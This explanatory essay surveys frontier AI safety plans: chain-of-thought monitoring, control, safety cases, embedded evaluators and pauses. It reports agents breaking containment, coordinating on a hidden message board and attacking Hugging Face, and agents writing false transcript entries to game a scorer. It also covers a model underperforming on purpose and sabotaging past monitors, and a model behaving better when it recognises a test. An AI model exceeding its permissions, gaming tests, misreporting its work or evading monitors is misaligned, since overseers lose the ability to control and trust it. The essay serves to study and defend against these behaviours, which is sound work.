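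Bowman gives a partial answer. He wanted the company to help put the largest decisions in the hands of democratically legitimate institutions, and one of his goals for the second chapter is to offer AI tools that help people make better decisions. Dai had read these passages but found them insufficient, because Bowman did not ask whether the institutions would be up to the task or how a developer could help them.

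Greenblatt's account of the handoff addresses more of Dai's concern. He thinks an AI must have philosophical ability and sound judgment, among other things, before people defer to it, and he would leave long-term questions of value, such as how people should govern the Earth, to humans. He admits that today's best experts disagree strongly about AI risk, so an AI with expert judgment might reproduce their disagreement. He guesses that expert-level judgment would still be enough, partly because AI workers could pursue many approaches in parallel and settle some disputes by experiment.

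Greenblatt disagreed more sharply with Bowman's goal, which is for the automated researchers to find a way to align substantially superhuman AI. He objected that Bowman had named no concrete research that might achieve this, and thought the few candidates he knew of would probably fail. He would have companies stop at AIs that match the best human experts, hand the work to those AIs, and put off the need to build anything far smarter for more than three years. One commenter answered that less careful developers would soon have similar systems, so the careful company might feel forced to build a superhuman one first. Greenblatt's plan therefore relies on the American government, working with its allies, to stop everyone from building superhuman AI.

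## Readable reasoning, monitoring and containment

A developer that wants AI to do its safety research will probably use models before it can be sure they are trustworthy. Several lists therefore include safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to cause harm. Bowman wanted protections around early transformative systems strong enough to stop a model that was trying to do serious damage. The second line of defence described by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind has the same purpose, as does much of Hobbhahn's first layer.

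Researchers have no agreed way to measure how good a model's intentions are, but they can build a deliberately misaligned model and count how often it gets past the safeguards. Bowman thought this work might matter as much as ordinary alignment research before transformative AI arrives, partly because its progress is easier to measure. A safeguard that stops the test model may not stop a more capable one, so the tests have to be repeated with every generation of models.

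### Three demands on written reasoning

A model's chain of thought gives its developer a chance to catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn wrote that the field had been very lucky that current models do so much of their reasoning in text people can see. He asked for reasoning that people can read and that accurately reflects why the model acts as it does. He also wanted developers to monitor it closely.

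Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program and instead deletes the test that exposes the bug. If it reasons in a private shorthand, its reasoning may be accurate, but nobody can read it. If it writes that the test was out of date, when it deleted the test to get a passing score, the explanation is readable but misleading. If it writes plainly that deleting the test is the quickest way to pass, the developer still gains nothing if nobody reads that reasoning until a customer complains.

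Training can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy without anyone noticing. Hobbhahn warned that punishing a model for signs of scheming might reduce the scheming or just teach the model to hide it. Rewarding tidy, readable reasoning carries a similar risk. He wanted hundreds of tests of whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, and thought researchers had left much easy work undone. Developers can also avoid training on the reasoning, which means tolerating text that looks alarming. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chance to read models' reasoning as "new and fragile" in its subtitle. Its co-authors included Hobbhahn, Greenblatt and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so some of the companies' own staff, as well as their critics, were concerned about losing that chance.

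### What readable reasoning is worth paying for

Hobbhahn thought developers should be willing to pay up to twice as much for readable reasoning in normal uses, and up to five times as much in high-stakes ones. He thought that giving it up when it less than doubles the cost would be "shooting ourselves in the foot".

The earlier example of a developer with a 26-week lead shows how much he was asking. In that example, AI did three-quarters of the research five times faster than people could, so fourteen weeks of work achieved what would otherwise have taken 35. If chips limit the pace and readable reasoning doubles the computing power each task needs, the AI would do its share only 2.5 times faster than people, and the fourteen weeks would be worth about 25. If each task needed five times the computing power, the AI would work no faster than people, and the gain would disappear. Automated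 research inside a company is a high-stakes use, so the extra computing power could be required where the company most wants speed. The company could make up some of the loss by taking chips away from its products.

The main argument against keeping reasoning readable is competition. A developer that does this alone gives customers a more expensive product and loses time to rivals, but nobody falls behind if every developer does it. Hobbhahn therefore wanted all developers to agree to keep reasoning readable, although his plan otherwise assumed that nobody would stop racing. Readable reasoning could also make a developer less careful if it does not reflect what the model is doing.

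The case for giving something up to keep reasoning readable is strongest when agents with access to a company's own systems would otherwise work without anyone knowing why they act. When a chatbot drafts letters, people can usually judge the letters themselves. Hobbhahn said he would change his view if heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) led models to develop a language of their own. He would then want developers to say so as soon as possible and put serious effort into decoding it.

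### Turning reasoning into a safeguard

In January 2025 Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to make monitoring work, though it looked inexpensive. A small, fast model could read everything a larger one produces. Probes, which are simple detectors of patterns in a model's internal activity, use so little compute that a company could run thousands at once. He wanted monitors to read both reasoning and actions, and to look for signs such as hidden goals and attempts to reduce oversight or acquire resources. He considered it more important to monitor agents working inside the developer than ordinary chatbots.

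Setting the threshold for an alarm is harder than building the detector. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand raises about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the company needs about 63 people working eight-hour days. A second, slower monitor that dismissed 95% of the false alarms would leave about 59 alarms to check, but it might also dismiss some real ones.

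Some dangers become clear only as a pattern across many users or many records of a model's work. Bowman also thought that safeguards that look at many records together would raise new technical problems. For example, an agent that leaves a note in a shared folder may be doing nothing wrong, but a thousand agents answering one another's notes could be organising something.

### The Hugging Face incident

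Something close to that happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, mainly on an internal research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day.

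The agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could pass their tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. OpenAI's safeguards therefore failed against an easier opponent than the scheming model that the lists are meant to guard against.

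| Measure on the lists | State during the incident |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Present, but agents got round it |
| Readable reasoning | Present |
| Monitoring of reasoning | In use elsewhere at OpenAI, missing from these evaluations |
| Filters and instructions that OpenAI applies to its products | Missing; OpenAI had turned the hacking filters off on purpose, to measure full ability |
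| A firm plan for responding to warnings | Weak |
| Defence against a model that hides its reasoning from people | Untested |

The missing monitors are the clearest departure from the lists. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. It says the monitoring system OpenAI had in place by August would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but it is the company's own judgment after the event. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess safeguards because these were outside their agreed scope.

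Paging staff earlier would have helped only if someone had acted, and people had failed to act on earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these failures in its summary of OpenAI's technical report. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, while the leaders handling the incident still did not understand what the board meant.

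Hobbhahn had asked developers to decide beforehand how they would respond to each kind of evidence. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind, under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also paused some training, and now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing.

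Leaving instructions and filters out of the test also mattered. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents running with the software and instructions of its public products were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Developers have to remove some of these protections to find the limits of what a model can do, so isolation and monitoring matter more in tests of dangerous abilities than in ordinary use. Yet OpenAI had monitored these tests less closely than its own programmers' daily work.

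### What the agents' reasoning revealed

The agents' written reasoning helped investigators after the attack. One agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and carried on. Others refused to take part, and one called the hacking clearly unethical. Without these passages, investigators could still have seen what the agents did, but would have had much less evidence of whether the agents understood that it was outside their task.

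The records of the agents' actions were less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of those they examined, although all the examples they saw were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. The investigators suggest that they may have left it alone because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. If the investigators are right, a monitor that read only actions would have relied on a partly false record.

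Reading at this scale is also difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI agents to analyse them, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that took time to catch and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose work they were reading. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. Hobbhahn's proposal to have one model watch another has the same weakness if the two share a developer and much of their training.

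On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These breaches began with faulty containment, and monitoring is especially useful against this kind of mistake because it can raise an alarm even when the isolation fails. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and independent researchers to investigate the most serious, including how the motives behind them arose in training.

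### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and took this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

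Most of these results come from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But one finding needed no such instruction. Gizmodo quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, as saying that simply telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on control over its own reasoning, against 16.1% for Sol, and that a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when Astra had instructions to evade it. OpenAI's deployed monitors also read actions, so that last figure does not measure the whole system.

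OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rests on the model's better behaviour. The company built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond its target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI has reduced a failure it knew about, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. OpenAI warned that future incidents may look different.

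OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. To the extent that the flags depend on reading the reasoning, this drop could reflect weaker detection instead of less misbehaviour. For example, if monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. Checking outcomes without relying on the chain of thought would separate the two explanations.

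Part of the dispute concerns Astra's design. Tech Brew explains that earlier models write out intermediate steps, whereas a model with recurrent depth can loop its internal calculations back through itself before it writes anything. Greenblatt warned in the same outlet that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the depth of Astra's hidden calculation is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. According to the post, this removes the worst fears, but Astra is still a step towards models that do more of their reasoning out of sight.

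Pachocki defended the design but has expressed doubts about monitoring. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that monitoring could become more challenging for reasons that do not depend on architecture, though he thought OpenAI could strengthen it. In an essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he wrote that the ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Korbak, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute when he co-wrote the 2025 paper and is now at OpenAI, told followers that he was deeply worried by the trend. The Stack quotes him as saying that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now".

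Outsiders need a way to tell how far the trend has gone. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from Google DeepMind researchers and estimates how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Redwood's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish evidence of how design and training methods affect monitoring. It also covers designs that would let agents communicate through internal signals instead of text. Investigators of the July attack could read the message board because the agents wrote in words.

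After July, OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra, including use by outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. The company is therefore reading far more of its models' reasoning just as that reasoning has become less informative. Astra has not clearly reached the point at which Hobbhahn's plan falls back on control. But he estimated in 2025 that control needed about 100 times the work Redwood had done, and that the companies needed to do this work on their most advanced systems.

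## Evaluations, safety cases and outside judges

A company that can read less of its models' reasoning needs other reasons to believe it can safely continue. Most lists and company frameworks provide these through a series of steps. The company tests each model for dangerous abilities and must strengthen its safeguards if it finds any. It then writes a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the safeguards are enough. Someone who had no part in building the model judges the case, and if they reject it, the company has to pause or limit the model's use further.

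### Tests that trigger safeguards

In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra. A significant number of training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to systems that met the new standard, starting with safety research. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra had this ability, though the Hugging Face attack had given it another reason for caution.

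A company has to set its threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, by a margin that depends on how long the safeguard takes to build. Suppose a model would be dangerous at 80% on a hacking test, scores rise by five points a month, and the safeguard takes four months. The company has to act at 60% or earlier. If AI doubles the pace of research, the company has to act at 40%, when the model may still look harmless. Bowman hoped that better forecasts would reduce the guesswork in setting this margin and in some cases narrow it. But he expected such margins to become unsustainable once models begin to qualify as transformative. A company would then need fast, mostly automatic tests for every significant advance, including those it learns about from published research or from its own users.

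Bowman also wanted the results to convince outsiders. A company that finds its own model dangerous will probably have to persuade others that similar models are dangerous too, ideally with what he called a "smoking gun". A recording of the model breaking into a well-defended test network without help might persuade them, but a test score of 61% would not.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can distort the result. It can fail on purpose when the test measures ability, or behave better than usual when the test measures behaviour. OpenAI's testers had already found that Astra could underperform without being detected when they pushed it to evade monitoring.

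Developers can partly guard against a model deliberately failing a test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends retraining the model on human demonstrations of the dangerous task before concluding that it lacks the ability. If the model still fails, the developer has strong evidence that it cannot do the task, at least by the methods demonstrated.

Retraining gives no such help with tests of behaviour, because the tester wants to know how the model acts when nobody corrects it. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see a rate of 1%. If the next version recognised 95% of tests, they would see 0.25% and might report a fourfold improvement, even though the agent behaves no better in real tasks. A developer can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real work,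 but a more capable model will also be better at spotting the differences.

Bowman expected companies to need a separate safety case showing that their tests still catch what they are designed to catch. He thought that models in his second chapter would be able to plan without writing out their reasoning, and so could influence any test they recognized. OpenAI now asks its staff to track whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behavior, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the company's training guidelines.

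### Tests that run out

In 2024, TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* described how lawmakers and executives were converging on a plan to test models for danger. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, thought the plan might rely on tests that did not yet exist. More tests exist now, but the best models are approaching the limit of what some of them can measure. OpenAI's models had already solved most of ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July attack, and the agents mostly discussed the tasks that remained. The remaining tasks, which could still distinguish strong models from stronger ones, were therefore also the ones where cheating was most attractive.

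A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum on it. A saturated test can still trigger a safeguard, but it can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it. Bowman's rule of having tests ready one level ahead is meant to prevent this, but it requires people to write tasks harder than anything current models can do, and to know the correct answers.

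In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University says that evaluations are becoming less accurate as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a system with tools, and then many agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that evaluators can learn much from the results about behaviour outside the test settings.

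By the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared standards under which a company proves that its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to cross a set level of capability. They would define the levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text and does not depend on a stock of tasks. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better.

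Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also does not show which dangerous ability a model has gained, so a company would still need tests of hacking or biology to decide which safeguards to build.

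### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other industries wrote them long before AI companies took an interest, and Clymer and colleagues count six British industries that use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a limit of 0.1% on the chance of catastrophe during the period of use, and want lower limits for worse outcomes.

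They sort the arguments a developer could make into four categories.

| Argument | What the developer claims | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Testers overlook a strategy, or users add software that makes the model more capable |
| Control | The system could not cause a catastrophe with the present safeguards in place | A model or user finds a way past the safeguards that testers missed |
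| Trustworthiness | The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | A rare input or unfamiliar setting brings out bad behaviour, or the model is waiting for a good opportunity |
| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge another system to be safe | The advisers are mistaken or are themselves misaligned |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to argue from models' inability to cause a catastrophe while models are weak, then from control, trustworthiness and finally deference to AI advisers. Deference requires arguing that the advisers are trustworthy, which is close to the judgment Greenblatt wants people to make before a handoff. Clymer and colleagues also rate sixteen more specific arguments on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and none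 gets the top rating on all three.

OpenAI already combines two of the categories. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that alignment matters more as the model gains access to the outside world. It therefore most needs a trustworthiness argument when the model has the most freedom and a failure would be hardest to contain.

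### An outline case

Suppose a company wants 5,000 copies of a new model to do alignment research for three months on its own computers, without internet access. The company could build its safety case by following the six steps that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

1. **Describe the whole system.** It includes the copies, the monitors that read their work, the servers and the staff who answer alarms.
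2. **Name the unacceptable outcomes.** The model might copy its weights out of the company, attack another organisation, or sabotage the research on which the next model's safety will depend.
3. **Justify the assumptions about the setting.** The company shows, for example, that outsiders cannot reach the weights and that the computers really are offline.
4. **Divide the system into parts.** The smallest useful part is one agent with its monitor.
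5. **Assess each part alone.** Testers instruct an agent to escape, and count how often it succeeds.
6. **Assess the parts together.** Agents might help one another past a safeguard that would have stopped any one of them.

A company might divide a total risk limit of 0.1% into 0.03% for escape, 0.03% for an attack and 0.04% for sabotage. If all 300 escape attempts in a test fail, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. The company would need about 10,000 failures in a row to get below 0.03%, and even that result would apply only to a model that tries once, using the kinds of tricks the testers thought of. Most of the numbers in such a safety case would therefore rest on judgment.

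Sabotage is harder still, because a control argument depends on people noticing the bad result, and they may not be able to tell subtly false research from an honest mistake. The company would probably have to argue instead that the model is trustworthy, and so rely on behavioural tests that a model can recognise as tests.

The last step is the easiest to neglect. A safety case that covered ExploitGym agents one at a time would have left out the message board that hundreds of them used to join the July attack.

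People who write a safety case are looking for reasons to approve the system, and reviewers may not notice a danger that the case leaves out. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod, proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases, which concentrate on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues propose using both, with a team of outside experts writing the risk case. The two sides would answer each other in several rounds, and the judge would read both cases before deciding. Auditors would then monitor the system and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case, such as a newly discovered way to make the model ignore its rules.

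### Critics inside the company

Bowman wanted Anthropic to keep a few detailed drafts of safety cases for the situations it might plausibly face, and to choose safety research partly by whether it would fill a gap in one of them. In his description, the safety teams that build the safeguards would write the case. A compliance team for security and a stress-testing team for other technical measures would then look for faults in the claims the case relies on, and give a second approval to important discretionary decisions. The company's board, with help from outside partners and the trust that holds a controlling role at Anthropic, would make the final decision on matters such as releasing a new frontier model.

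The stress-testing team has to stay close enough to daily work to understand it, without doing so much of it that the team ends up judging its own work. It also needs managers who will act on what it finds. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees told OpenAI executives, months before the July attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, and the employees say nobody added any security measures. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for them. If internal critics had held a formal power of approval, the executives would at least have had to overrule them on the record.

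### OpenAI's September proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Clymer and colleagues had written mainly about deployment, but the July attack happened during testing. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

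Bu's report sets out the procedure for a safety case, which has to cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Another team member then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the case, and the people running the training have to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

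Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wanted OpenAI to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up, because good safeguards could otherwise hide how often a model tries to get round them.

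By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. Evaluations have stopped at least one release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it less honest about its own actions than its predecessor and more likely to push ahead without permission.

### A sceptic in charge

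A safety framework passes Bowman's LeCun Test if a sceptic of AI risk could run it safely, or at least could not hide a failure. Bowman compared a good policy to an ordinary cybersecurity standard, which protects even a company that doesn't expect an attack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A manager who considers harm on that scale a fantasy would have room to resolve every uncertain test result in the model's favour. OpenAI's staff did the opposite with Astra, but that was their choice, and this test of the framework assumes different staff. In August the company admitted that the framework was out of date and said it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*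 (2026).

The September guidelines do better. A sceptic could not quietly ignore an alert, because the run would stop, or alter the records of agents' actions, because the guidelines require tamper-proof storage. But the sceptic could acknowledge each alert and call it a false alarm. The dissent report would come from a colleague, and the vetoes would belong to executives who might share the sceptic's opinion. Board oversight is also loosely worded, since OpenAI says that its decisions "may be" reviewed with its safety advisers and overseen by a board committee. The guidelines satisfy only the weaker half of Bowman's test, because a sceptic could follow them and still run an unsafe training programme, though the records and published investigations would make a serious failure hard to hide.

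Bowman thought Anthropic's own policy had a similar gap. He found it hard to see how the policy could pass unless the company committed to accepting the judgment of outside organisations, possibly including government bodies, once they were competent to judge.

### Outside judges before 2026

Bowman called the lack of such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not address directly. He wanted them to be so widely trusted, across political lines, that refusing to work with them would make a developer look highly suspicious.

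METR was the closest thing to an outside judge, but it had never been a formal auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots. When it examined GPT-4 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it said it would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. In the early frameworks that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, but did not commit to accepting their decisions.

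More recently, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage work, including one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Separately, METR says one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Attacking a safeguard can reveal faults that its builders missed, while an outsider who only reviews a company's report depends on the evidence the company chose to include.

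### Evaluators with desks

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Both pledges went further than any audit the companies had yet accepted. California enacted a framework for third-party audits the same week, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

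Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compared the METR employees to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

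UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without permission, while those in the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent. METR's access doesn't give readers the full evidence, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative in its November report on the company's research speed.

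Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Clubic adds that Anthropic wants them to be financially and operationally independent of it. Its first named partner, the consultancy Accenture, fits that description poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

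METR is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also uses access and computing credits from AI companies. A donor-funded body could also struggle to grow as fast as the companies it examines. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that outside evaluation needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). If each developer paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, each evaluator would depend less on the company it examines.

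OpenAI's pledge ran into trouble sooner. In early October it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information and it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but it matters for embedded evaluation whoever is right, because evaluators get much of their useful information from employees who feel free to talk.

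On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests or internal use show them doing so, and whether monitors would catch the reasoning behind it.
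- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than METR's own proposal.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Apollo's questions are close to the claims a trustworthiness argument would need, so its answers could directly test a safety case. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

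Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. The three dismissed researchers also think that OpenAI has retreated from the promise. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a company would probably use the first model able to do most of its research internally before releasing it to customers.

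## Preparing to pause

An outside judge's rejection of a safety case protects people only if the company then stops some of its work. In the lists, "pause" refers to five different decisions, and each allows a different part of the work to continue.

| Kind of pause | What can continue | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a release | Training, and the company's own use of the model | Bowman; Karnofsky in 2023 |
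| Withdrawing a product from customers | Training, and sales of older models | Bowman |
| Stopping one training run | Other runs, research and all products | OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 |
| Stopping all frontier training at one company | Products already on sale, and everything rivals do | Bowman; Karnofsky in 2023; Hobbhahn |
| A pause by the whole field | Whatever the agreement allows | The AI Futures Project |

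Most of these publications warn about a model that speeds up AI research inside the company that built it. Withholding the model from customers is the easiest pause for the public to see, but it does not reduce this danger.

Bowman covers the widest range. He wants a company to be able to stop developing and deploying new frontier models until it has adequate safeguards, even though there is "no guarantee that this will be possible on any particular timeline". It might also have to cancel or drastically revise major deployments. He is considering a worst case where making transformative AI safe turns out to be extremely difficult.

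In 2023 Karnofsky sketched a voluntary standard that would apply once an AI seemed able to survive and multiply without human help. Given its own weights, such a system could plausibly run thousands of copies of itself, control tens of millions of dollars and withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. Its developer could not release it or scale up significantly without strong assurances about security and alignment. Reputable outsiders would test the company's security by trying to break in, and the company would publicly explain why it believed the system was aligned and invite comments.

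Hobbhahn wants leaders to be ready to "pause any further development", although he wrote his plan for a company that will not accept a delay of more than three months. Such a company would have to resolve the problem that prompted the pause within that time or break its own limit.

### What a company has to prepare

Bowman thinks preparation could determine whether a pause does fatal damage to a company's finances and morale or damage it can recover from. The financial risk depends on the kind of pause. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a month, spends $3.5 billion and has $12 billion in the bank, enough for 24 months. If it withdraws a product that brings in half its income while its bills for chips and staff stay the same, the money lasts six months. Stopping a training run doesn't reduce income until customers start moving to newer models elsewhere, though Vercel's data suggest that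 some move within weeks.

Staff may also leave. People who joined a company to build the best model can usually do that at a rival, and those who stay may wonder whether their shares will keep their value. Karnofsky advised AI companies in 2023 to tell investors and employees to expect decisions like this. Those who have been warned have less reason to fight a pause or resign over it.

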